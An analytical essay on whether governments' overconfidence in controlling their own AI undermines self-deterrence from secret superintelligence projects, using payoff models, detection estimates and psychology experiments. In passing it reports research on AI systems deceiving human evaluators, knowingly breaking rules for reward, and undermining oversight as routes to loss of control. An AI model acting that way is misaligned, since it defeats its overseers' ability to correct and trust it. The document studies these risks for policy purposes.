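# States' overconfidence in controlling their own AI relative to their rivals' AI

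## What would it mean for fear of losing control to deter a secret AI project?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer constrain or correct an AI system that acts in ways they did not intend. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some writers on international security expect this danger to restrain governments without much outside help. They reason that if a state secretly built a superintelligence in breach of an agreement, and the system escaped its makers' control, that state would be among the first victims, so a government that understood this would leave the project alone.

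Fear of losing control deters a government only if it believes its own AI might escape. A government can believe that a rival's AI might well escape control and still build its own, because it trusts its own engineers and institutions more than the rival's. Commentators more often describe a different situation, in which governments fear losing control of their own AI but build it anyway. *Nuclear fallacy*, an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both understand that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first.

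### The danger and the prize

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), describes loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for the severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The AI must be able to undermine oversight, be inclined to do so, and operate in a setting that gives it the access to do harm.

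The usual explanation for how such a propensity would arise is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. This may happen because developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the systems correct more often. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

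Misalignment is one route to loss of control, but Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that developers may still contain a misaligned system if their safeguards are good enough. A state may therefore be confident of its control because it expects its AI to be aligned, or because it expects its safeguards to hold if the AI is misaligned.

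Nobody knows how likely loss of control is. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 experimental studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength of the evidence, not a probability. Their evidence covers systems only up to mid-2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites reports from August 2026 as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly in pursuit of reward. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, while the majority did not. So a government that would like to think its own project is safe can find experts who agree.

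A state might pursue a secret AI project to gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to impose its will on all rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think superintelligence could confer a decisive *military* advantage under two conditions. The leap in capability would have to be sudden, since gradual progress would let other states keep pace, and the system would have to undermine the nuclear deterrents of existing powers. But according to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Deterrence, though, depends less on whether superintelligence would confer a decisive advantage than on whether governments believe it would.

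### Why an agreement tempts its parties to cheat

Several groups have proposed that states agree to hold off on developing powerful AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyses one such proposal, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres during the pause. The obvious way to break such an agreement is covert racing, in which a state secretly develops powerful AI while bound by an agreement not to, or while claiming to honour one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats detecting covert projects as a separate problem from monitoring declared organisations and chips, with its own methods.

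A rival's compliance makes cheating more attractive, because a state that builds alone has no competitor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could help enforce AI rules, reduces the decision to whether a state values a better chance of winning more than the safety it would lose by defecting, which the agreement brought to both sides.

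Gan uses illustrative payoffs to show the temptation to advance secretly. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly while the other pauses, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring it ends in a race.

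### Penalty deterrence and self-deterrence

The standard way to deter a secret AI project is for other states to inspect for violations and threaten to punish them. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own programme, which lowers the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, the payoff of an open race. A 32 percent chance of getting caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than compliance. At that level of monitoring, however, a state that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success.

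To deter a secret AI project, other governments must be able to detect it before it succeeds. If a state secretly tests a banned missile, they can find out a year later and still impose sanctions. They could not do this to a state that had used that year to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so Gan's model includes no punishment after a successful breakout. The threat to restart the race can also fail when the project is caught in time. When Gan replaced the model's mild risks with those of the scenario it is based on, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leading country preferred to stay paused even after catching its rival, because restarting would have made a disaster more likely. Its threat was therefore empty, and no amount of monitoring could deter the rival until about six months of safety research during the pause had made a race more survivable.

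Self-deterrence means holding back from an act because it may harm oneself, without any penalty from others. It requires no inspectors or credible threats, and it should work even on a project that nobody else ever discovers. It should also be strongest where the technology is most dangerous, which is where Gan's penalty fails. If winning might put a state beyond punishment, self-deterrence is the only restraint left on a state that expects to escape detection.

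The weakness of this deterrent is that it depends wholly on what the builder believes. A government that overrates its engineers can still fear sanctions or sabotage, because other states can make those threats plain. They have no comparable way to make it fear losing control of its own AI. Gan's payoffs also depend on what governments believe. The payoff of 3.2 for a secret advance already allows for a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and a high enough chance would remove the temptation by itself, but Gan describes these risks as the stakes that governments perceive.

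People who draft agreements seem unwilling to rely on self-deterrence alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, provides for challenge inspections on the ground that parties may otherwise fear cheating by rivals "despite the lose-lose nature of a race".

### Katzke and Futerman's argument

Katzke and Futerman make the fullest case for self-deterrence, and they start from a premise used to justify racing. Advocates of an American race to superintelligence say that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. If they are right, the system can defeat the armed forces of great powers, including the builder's own, so losing control of it would threaten the builder's survival.

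Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control also becomes more likely. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves extremely fast around the level of superintelligence, since otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. Such speed leaves little time to devise methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones. Competition also draws resources away from safety research. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in absolute terms, and claim only that anyone who believes a lead would be decisive therefore has to take the danger more seriously.

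Katzke and Futerman add two further dangers: war, because a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before its completion, and the end of checks and balances at home once a few people command a superintelligence. Both are weaker deterrents when the project is secret. A rival can attack only what it has found, so the fear of war is a fear of being caught and punished (though they think a project of this size would be very hard to hide). Leaders who expect to hold unchecked power at home may not mind the prospect. Loss of control is the danger that remains even if the project stays secret, although one part of the argument for its likelihood weakens. A rival that keeps the agreement puts no competitive pressure on the cheat, though the need to finish before discovery might.

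From these dangers Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt: each side prefers to refrain if the other refrains, and prefers to race if the other races. Their illustrative payoffs, from the point of view of one state, are these:

| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State refrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

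(The two mixed outcomes appear in their own table as "2,0" and "0,2". Those pairs match the description of a trust dilemma only if the second number belongs to the player whose choices form the rows. On the usual convention, refraining would be the better choice whatever the rival did.)

If the rival refrains, a state gets 10 by refraining and 2 by racing, so a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. If the rival races, a state that refrains gets nothing, so it races too. With these numbers, the state needs very little trust, because refraining is the better bet as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also refrain. This is why Katzke and Futerman hold that verification could be far from perfect and that enforcement would hardly be necessary. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches much the same view for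 any risk of catastrophe above a certain threshold.

### Where overconfidence enters

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion assumes that states are informed and rational. By "informed" they mean chiefly that a state knows what superintelligence could do for its power. But their conclusion also requires the state to know how dangerous its own project is. A government could fully understand how much power it might gain and still misjudge the danger, and even a rational government would then act on its mistaken estimate.

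Katzke and Futerman assign a payoff of only 2 to a state that races while its rival refrains, because they have counted the dangers of building. A government that felt sure of its control would expect more. If it put the figure above 10, the payoff for mutual restraint, it would face a prisoner's dilemma and prefer to race even if its rival refrained. If it made a smaller error and put the figure at 8, with the other numbers unchanged, it would still prefer mutual restraint. But to refrain itself, it would need to see a better than one-in-three chance that its rival was refraining, instead of one in nine. The rival cannot see which figure the government has in mind.

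*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a similar pair of games and relies on a similar assumption. Its model assumes that both countries perceive the risks of haste identically, and cooperation becomes stable once those perceived risks outweigh the advantage of arriving first. The study lists differing perceptions among its limitations and leaves them to later work. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect misjudgement. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss the danger as science fiction, and apparent success in aligning earlier systems may make governments complacent.

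A government might also estimate the danger correctly and go ahead anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Self-deterrence fails there too, but because of the officials' values, so better information about the risk would not change their minds. Overconfidence, by contrast, is a mistake about the facts, and it comes in two forms that are easy to confuse.

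*Overestimation* is rating one's own ability, control or success higher than it is. For example, a state might put the chance of losing control of its own AI at 5 percent when the true chance is 30 percent.

*Overplacement* is rating oneself above others when the facts do not support it. For example, a state might correctly estimate its own risk of losing control of its AI at 30 percent but overestimate its rival's at 60 percent, when it is also 30.

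A state can overestimate its control of its own AI without overrating that control relative to its rivals', or the reverse. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, a 2008 psychology paper, Moore and Healy report that people overestimate how well they did on difficult tasks but believe they did worse than others, and that both errors reverse on easy tasks. Controlling a superintelligence is presumably difficult, so if governments thought about AI in the same way, they would be too confident in their own control and even more confident in their rivals'.

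The two errors also affect different decisions. Overestimation directly weakens self-deterrence, so the state in the first example may well build even if it thinks its rival is equally competent. The state in the second example fears its own project as much as the facts warrant, and overplacement alone gives it no reason to build. But it thinks the rival's project is twice as dangerous as it really is.

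## How large must a state think its own risk is before it holds back?

Overestimating its control over its own AI may lead a state to cheat on an agreement, depending on how much risk the state would accept if it judged that risk correctly. A simple model can be used to calculate this maximum acceptable risk for a state whose rival keeps the agreement.

### The threshold

Suppose a state believes that a superintelligence it built would escape its control with probability q. If control holds, the state gains W, the value it places on a decisive lead. If control fails, it loses D, the cost of the disaster. If it complies, it keeps what it has, which counts as zero. On average, building is then worth

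(1 − q)W − qD

and the state does better to comply once this falls below zero. That happens when q exceeds the threshold risk, q*:

q* = W / (W + D)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to W. If losing control would be as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it would be 99 times as bad, 1 percent. The possibility that the project produces no superintelligence at all doesn't change the threshold, because it reduces the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion.

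The formula comes from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the August 2026 post, which uses it to find q*, the point above which the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. In the post's model, the first superintelligence determines what happens to everyone, and if both states build, each has an even chance of being first.

The post was a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". This holds only for someone who thinks the catastrophe no worse than victory is good. Ash was worried about what happens to the side that loses the race, but that loss does not appear in the formula, because a state cannot lose a race to a rival that is not running. It does affect how much trust a state needs. With the post's payoffs, a risk of 20 percent and D at nine times W, a state should pause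 if it sees at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will pause too. If losing the race would be three times as bad as winning would be good, it needs 62 percent. (Once the rival is certainly racing, the cost of disaster may drop out of the decision altogether, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds.)

Other models, including the one by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, contain a similar switch. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Root finds that adding cumulative existential risks to the model could make cooperation possible.

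The models agree much less about where the threshold lies. The August 2026 post calls a ratio of nine to one "pretty conservative", because losing control would mean losing the human future. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets continued agreement at 1, disaster at 0 and victory at no more than 1.5. A state therefore stands to gain at most 0.5 or lose 1, so the threshold is at most one in three. (The paper prints a different formula for the threshold, but this figure follows from its own condition for a stable agreement.) The paper adds that a state which valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put victory somewhere between 2 and 10. That would raise the threshold to between 50 and 90 percent, and hardly any plausible fear of losing control would deter such a state.

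The gap arises because, in the second paper, a state can lose no more than what it now has in a disaster but can gain much of what everyone else has by winning. That seems a fair description of how some governments have thought about conquest, though it leaves out any concern for the rest of humanity. It also means that persuading a government to take superintelligence seriously can push it toward both caution and racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that governments convinced enough to worry about safety would also see that military and economic dominance was at stake. In the formula, they would raise their estimates of both q and W, and the threshold would rise as well.

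*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) fixes the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent and calculates how bad the catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause alongside its rival. On the simple formula above, it would have to be 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, the paper's own formula gives only about 1.6 times, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty it considers. The threshold is lower because when both states pause in this model, each still has an even chance of winning the prize, and of doing so safely, so it has less to gain by rushing.

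In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is behind is also harder to restrain. A state whose lead would give it a 73 percent chance of winning when both behave alike prefers a joint pause once the catastrophe is about 0.4 times as bad as victory is good. The state behind prefers a pause only once the catastrophe is about 2.8 times as bad. The same belief about the danger can therefore hold back the leader and leave the other state willing to cheat. Roussel and colleagues note that states act on perceived costs rather than real ones, but they leave the case of differing beliefs to future work.

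### When bias matters

If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10 percent. When the true risk is 20 percent, a state that knows this expects to lose W on average by building, so it complies. If it instead believes the risk is 5 percent, it expects to gain half of W, so it cheats. When the true risk is 60 percent and the state believes it is 40, its error is larger, at 20 points instead of 15, but it still holds back because 40 percent is above the threshold. A state that believes the risk is 2 percent when it is 8 would build even if it knew the truth, because both figures are below the threshold.

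Bias matters only when it moves a state's estimate of its own risk across the threshold. In the first example, the state estimated the risk at a quarter of its true level. If it always did so, it would wrongly cheat whenever the true risk was between 10 and 40 percent. Above 40 percent, even its underestimate would be high enough to make it hold back. The expected loss from wrongly cheating grows with the true risk, from a tenth of W at 11 percent to almost three times W at 39 percent. The rest of the world would also suffer in any disaster, though it never had a chance of winning the prize.

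This helps to explain why people who agree that governments are overconfident can still disagree about whether it matters. Someone who thinks the true risk is 90 percent can expect governments to hold back even if they greatly underestimate it, but someone who thinks it is 15 percent cannot. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of an extreme catastrophe at 10 percent or more. The surveys did not cover secret state projects, but they suggest that a threshold of 10 percent would fall near the middle of expert opinion, so a government's choice of advisers could determine whether it holds back.

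A worse disaster partly offsets a state's tendency to underestimate its own risk. If D is 99 times W, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and a state that sees only a quarter of its risk will hold back whenever the true figure is above 4 percent. But if officials regard loss of control as science fiction and put q at zero, they will not hold back at any value of D.

Overprecision, which means being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants, can have the same effect. A government's advisers might see a 75 percent chance that their safety methods work perfectly and a 25 percent chance that the methods rest on a mistake and would fail 80 percent of the time. The combined risk is 20 percent, twice the threshold, even though the advisers think the project is probably safe. If the government treats "probably safe" as "safe", it ignores the possibility of a mistake, its q falls to zero and it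 builds. This can happen even if everyone is right about which possibility is more likely.

Two simplifications in the model make self-deterrence look stronger than it may be. The first is that the model treats q as fixed, although a state can partly choose it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that a cheating state with a commanding lead could use some of that lead to work on safety, until cheating became attractive again. A state whose rival complies is well placed to do this, at least if it does not fear discovery.

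The other is that the state either builds a superintelligence or does nothing. Real agreements would probably limit capability, and a state could go slightly over the limit. The extra risk would be small, but so would the extra advantage, and the threshold falls with the advantage. If going a little over the limit is worth 0.05 to a state that counts the disaster as a loss of 9, it should hold back once the risk reaches about half a percent. Whether fear prevents such creeping violations depends on whether the danger or the advantage rises faster as systems improve. For fear to prevent them, the state must also be able to tell a risk of a quarter of a percent from a risk of 1 percent, which nobody currently knows how to do.

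### The price of overconfidence in inspections

An agreement can add the fear of getting caught to the fear of losing control. Let d be the chance that other states detect the project and stop it before it succeeds, and let P be the penalty that the cheat then pays. The state cheats if

(1 − d)[(1 − q)W − qD] > dP

The left side is what it expects to gain if it escapes detection, multiplied by the chance of escaping. If the term in square brackets is negative, the state complies without any inspectors. If it is positive, call it G, and the chance of detection needed to deter the state is G / (G + P). With W at 1 and D at 9, the results for three sizes of penalty are these:

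| Believed own risk | Expected gain if undetected | Detection needed, P = 0.25 | Detection needed, P = 1 | Detection needed, P = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.0 | none | none | none |
| 10% | 0 | none | none | none |
| 5% | 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 11% |
| 2% | 0.8 | 76% | 44% | 17% |
| 0% | 1.0 | 80% | 50% | 20% |

If the true risk is 20 percent and the state knows it, the agreement needs no detection at all. If the state believes the risk is 5 percent, and the penalty is as large as the prize, inspectors must be able to catch a third of secret projects in time. Other states have to provide that detection to make up for the state's overconfidence. With the same penalty, inspectors who can catch half of secret projects in time can deter even a state that is completely sure of its control. An agreement can therefore work when a government doesn't recognise the danger of its own AI, if its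 partners can monitor its data centres well enough.

Gan's figure of 32 percent follows from the same formula, with a gain of 0.7 and a penalty of 1.5. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* instead models detection as setting off an open race, in which the cheating state keeps any head start it has gained. If victory is worth 1.5 and the chance of disaster is 10 percent, cheating pays only if the head start gives the state at least a 74 percent chance of winning. This threshold falls to 70 percent if the state puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent, and to 67 percent if it sees no danger. A state that is more confident in its own safety therefore needs less of a head start to gain from cheating, so its rivals have to detect the cheating sooner to deter it.

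All of these figures concern detection before the project succeeds. Suppose that inspectors would eventually uncover 60 percent of secret AI projects, but only 20 percent before completion. If every discovery led to punishment, the 60 percent chance of being caught would easily deter a state that believed its risk was 5 percent. If success puts the state beyond punishment, only the 20 percent chance matters, and the state cheats. Deterring it would then require a penalty twice the value of the prize, which is hard to arrange when the prize is dominance over everyone who might impose the penalty.

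How high d could be in practice depends partly on the size of the data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well satellites, power records and informants would find hidden data centres of different sizes. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below that. A facility with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

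Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. When a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to hide. They also estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million or so advanced AI chips may be impossible to trace to an owner. As algorithms improve, a dangerous project will need fewer chips, and d will fall unless detection improves too. Their analysis covers only detection, so it does not estimate P.

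Others are more hopeful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that a state could keep such an operation secret. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a superintelligence project could stay hidden. Neither source gives a value for d, but if either is right, d would be well above a half for a project of that size, and a confident state would comply too.

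Raising d also has drawbacks. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, argues that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while measures to protect it leave doubts. Katzke and Futerman accept that this trade-off has prevented many arms control agreements. They expect it to be milder for superintelligence, because a state could keep its largest training sites separate from the computers its military uses, and inspectors would then see little else of value.

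Better inspections alone may not be enough to deter cheating, because a state's decision depends on what it believes the detection rate, d, to be. A government that overrates its ability to control an AI may also overrate its ability to hide one. If the true detection rate is 50 percent, a state that puts its own risk at 5 percent should comply. But if it believes the rate is 20 percent, it will cheat, and it will be caught only half the time.

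### When the least worried state decides

Fear of losing control of AI can fail to prevent it from being built, even if no state is biased. If several states can build it, the outcome depends on the one that worries least. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their hypothetical cases, any of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead.

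In their model, each agent estimates the value of some step that would affect everyone, and takes the step if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, which are too high as often as they are too low. If each agent has a probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, and there are N agents whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

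The chance that at least one agent takes a harmful step grows quickly with the number of agents. If the step's harm equals one standard deviation of the agents' errors in estimating it, a single agent takes it about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one takes it is about half.

For secret AI projects, suppose again that the true risk is 20 percent and the threshold is 10 percent. Each state's estimate is right on average, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A state cheats only if it underestimates the risk by more than 10 points, which happens about 11 percent of the time. The second column below gives the chance that at least one state cheats. The third column gives the same chance if all the states are mildly optimistic, with estimates averaging 15 percent instead of 20.

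| States able to build | Estimates average 20% (no bias) | Estimates average 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 27% |
| 2 | 20% | 46% |
| 5 | 43% | 79% |

A bias of five points would not by itself push a typical state across the threshold, but combined with ordinary disagreement among five states, it makes cheating by at least one of them likely. This risk is much lower under an agreement between two countries than in a world where many countries can build the AI, which is one reason to keep the number of capable states small.

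Bostrom and colleagues assume that every agent acts for the common good. States mostly do not, which makes the problem worse. A state counts its own dominance as a gain, while its rivals would count it as a loss, so it will accept risks that the states together would refuse. Bostrom and colleagues note that self-interested bidders in an auction face a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bid tends to come from whoever has most overestimated the item's value.

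Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their own estimate, and a state could do something similar. Before it cheats, it should consider that other capable states have looked at the same technology and held back, which suggests that its own estimate of the risk is too low. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where errors have a standard deviation of one, each of two agents should act only if the step's value appears to be at least 0.54, and each of four only if it appears to be at least 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues on similar grounds that the curse does not afflict every kind of agent, because those who know they are fallible will act more cautiously.

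That is a fair correction, but it helps least with the governments that matter most here, the overconfident ones, because they do not think of themselves as fallible. Overplacement can also do damage here, even though the rival complies. A state that believes its engineers are better than everyone else's can assume that the others hold back because they, unlike it, could not control a superintelligence, and so learn nothing from their caution.

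Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that agents pool their information or vote. In the example with five unbiased states, acting on the average of their estimates would cut the chance of a wrong decision to build from 43 percent to about 0.3 percent, and a majority vote would cut it to about 1 percent. An agreement to refrain resembles such a vote. But a state planning a secret project is like a nation in another of their examples, which wants to vote but has already decided to go ahead whatever the result.

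Everything so far assumes that the states make their errors independently, which is doubtful because their advisers read much of the same published research and may test their systems in similar ways. If the errors were perfectly correlated, five states would be no more likely to produce a cheat than one, and the chance of a cheat would fall from 43 percent to 11 percent. With a correlation of one half, it would be about 30 percent. But correlated errors also mean that when one state wrongly concludes that building is safe, the others probably have too, so several secret projects may start at once. Sharing their estimates would not help, since averaging removes only the errors that differ between states. A vote would not help either if every government believed that the risk was 5 percent, because all of them would want to build.

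### Leaders who value the outcomes differently

States may also differ in their thresholds. If one government thinks that losing control would be only four times as bad as winning would be good, its threshold is 20 percent. Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, it would build at 15 percent, while a more cautious government with the same information would comply. For everyone else, the effect is much the same as if the first government had underestimated the danger.

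The people who decide may value the outcomes differently than their countries do. An essay in TIME argues that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. In the comments on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader suggests that a leader could see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make W enormous. The post's author doubts that government officials think about this now, but says heads of AI companies might. The reader replies that officials will begin to think about it at about the time they begin to take the danger seriously, since both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues mention that a governing party facing an election may also put short-term decisions ahead of the country's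 long-term interest.

D also varies. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might burn off the earth's atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. For someone with Compton's values, D is so large that almost any risk is above the threshold. Under the theory of states that Katzke and Futerman adopt, a state would accept more risk, because it regards being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case, no better than extinction.

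A leader's position at home can also move the threshold. The formula sets the value of compliance at zero, on the assumption that a state which complies keeps what it has. But a ruler who expects to lose power unless something changes sees compliance as a loss. If that expected loss is 1, the same size as the prize, the threshold with D at 9 doubles from 10 to 20 percent. Other governments cannot observe these private stakes or what the ruler believes about the risk, so they would be unwise to design their inspections around a threshold of 10 percent. For a state that puts D at four times W and its own risk at 5 percent, with a penalty equal to the prize, the detection rate needed to deter it is 43 percent instead of 33 percent.

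## What do experiments show about optimism and the illusion of control?

A government that underestimates its own risk of losing control by even a few percentage points may build an AI that it otherwise wouldn't have built. Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1970s, mostly in students, and have described two relevant tendencies. The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence over an outcome. Optimism bias is the tendency to underestimate the chance of bad events and overestimate the chance of good ones, especially for oneself. Later experiments have cast doubt on both, though textbooks long treated them as settled. The remaining evidence gives some reason to think that states will overestimate their own control, but much less reason to think that they will overestimate it relative to their rivals'.

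### Lottery tickets and the illusion of control

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, proposed that people become too confident in games of chance when the game has features of a game of skill. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe the best known of Langer's six studies, in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, each with a picture of a football player. Of the 53 buyers, 27 picked their own ticket and 26 were handed one. Just before the draw, Langer offered to buy back each ticket at a price the owner named. Buyers who had picked their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

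In another of Langer's studies, some participants learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket over several days, while others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange the ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64 percent kept their old ticket, compared with 32 percent of the others. Langer concluded that four features of skilled activities encourage the illusion of control: choice, involvement, familiarity and competition. A national AI project would have all four of these features.

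However, the price someone puts on a ticket is poor evidence of how likely they think it is to win. Bar-Hillel and Neter offered students a small payment to swap one lottery ticket for another, and fewer than half agreed, but more than 90 percent agreed to swap pens. Further tests ruled out that students overrated their own ticket's chances. They seem to have refused because they could imagine their regret if the ticket they gave away won. Officials might refuse to give up an AI project for the same reason, in which case a better estimate of the danger would do little to change their minds.

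*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) tested whether having a choice changes how likely people think they are to succeed, in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first nine, people who chose their own lottery numbers, colours or chocolates were no more confident of a good result than people who received them at random. The measures were sensitive enough to detect real control. When some numbers had better odds than others, people who could choose bet an average of 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for people who couldn't. When all the numbers had equal odds, both groups bet an average of 18 cents.

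A small effect did appear when a prize lay in one of three identical boxes. Participants who picked a box put its chances at 35.6 percent, and those who were assigned one said 32.1 percent. Klusowski and colleagues then asked some people for estimates before anyone had a box, and between a quarter and a third already thought the boxes had unequal odds. Those people picked the box they already favoured, so choosing had not changed what they believed. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people. The share who gave the boxes unequal odds was 22.0 percent among those who had picked a box, 22.2 percent among those who had been given one, and 20.7 percent among those who answered beforehand.

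If governments behave the same way, the ones that start AI projects are those that already feel in control, and starting a project does not give them that feeling.

Clark and Wohl think the new experiments attack something of a straw man. Real lottery players choose birthdays because they already believe those numbers are special, and Clark and Wohl read Langer as saying that choice is only one of several things that can strengthen such a belief. Klusowski and colleagues also did not test competition, familiarity or involvement. But Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *Click'n'Roll*, note that experiments in economics have found little or no illusion of control, and they found none either.

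One related finding has held up better. In 1975 Langer and Jane Roth reported that people who do well early in a game of pure chance come to think they are good at it. Eben, Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce this online in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*. According to FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a replication database, they succeeded, though the effect was smaller than they had expected. An AI laboratory whose first few safety methods happened to work might make the same mistake.

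### When people have some real control

Unlike lottery players, engineers who try to control an AI can affect the outcome, though how much is an open question. Clark and Wohl point out that poker players and stock traders also overrate their skill, even though skill does matter in both activities.

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, argued that earlier researchers found an illusion of control only because they studied situations in which people had hardly any control. *The illusion of the illusion of control*, by Collins, describes an experiment in which Gino and colleagues had participants click a mouse to change the colour of a screen. When clicking worked 0 or 15 percent of the time, participants overestimated their control. When it worked 85 percent of the time, they underestimated it. They judged it correctly only when clicking worked 100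 percent of the time. Gino and colleagues concluded that people estimate their control imperfectly, guessing too high when they have little and too low when they have a lot.

The data behind this paper warrant some caution. In Many Co-Authors' *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, an online record of where the data came from, Moore states that Gino handled all the data files and that he never had access to the raw data. He adds that a direct replication of one of the three studies has largely reproduced the original results.

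If the pattern is real and the methods for controlling a superintelligence work well, a government would tend to underrate them and be more cautious than it needs to be. If the methods mostly fail, it would tend to overrate them, so self-deterrence would be weakest when the world most needs it.

A false sense of control can also reduce fear directly. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Some patients were given a dial and told it could reduce the carbon dioxide. They panicked less than the others, although the dial did nothing. An off switch might similarly calm a government even if it would not stop a superintelligence.

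### Is optimism bias an artefact?

In the classic study of optimism bias, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Since the students could not, on average, be luckier than the average student, Weinstein inferred that many of them were wrong.

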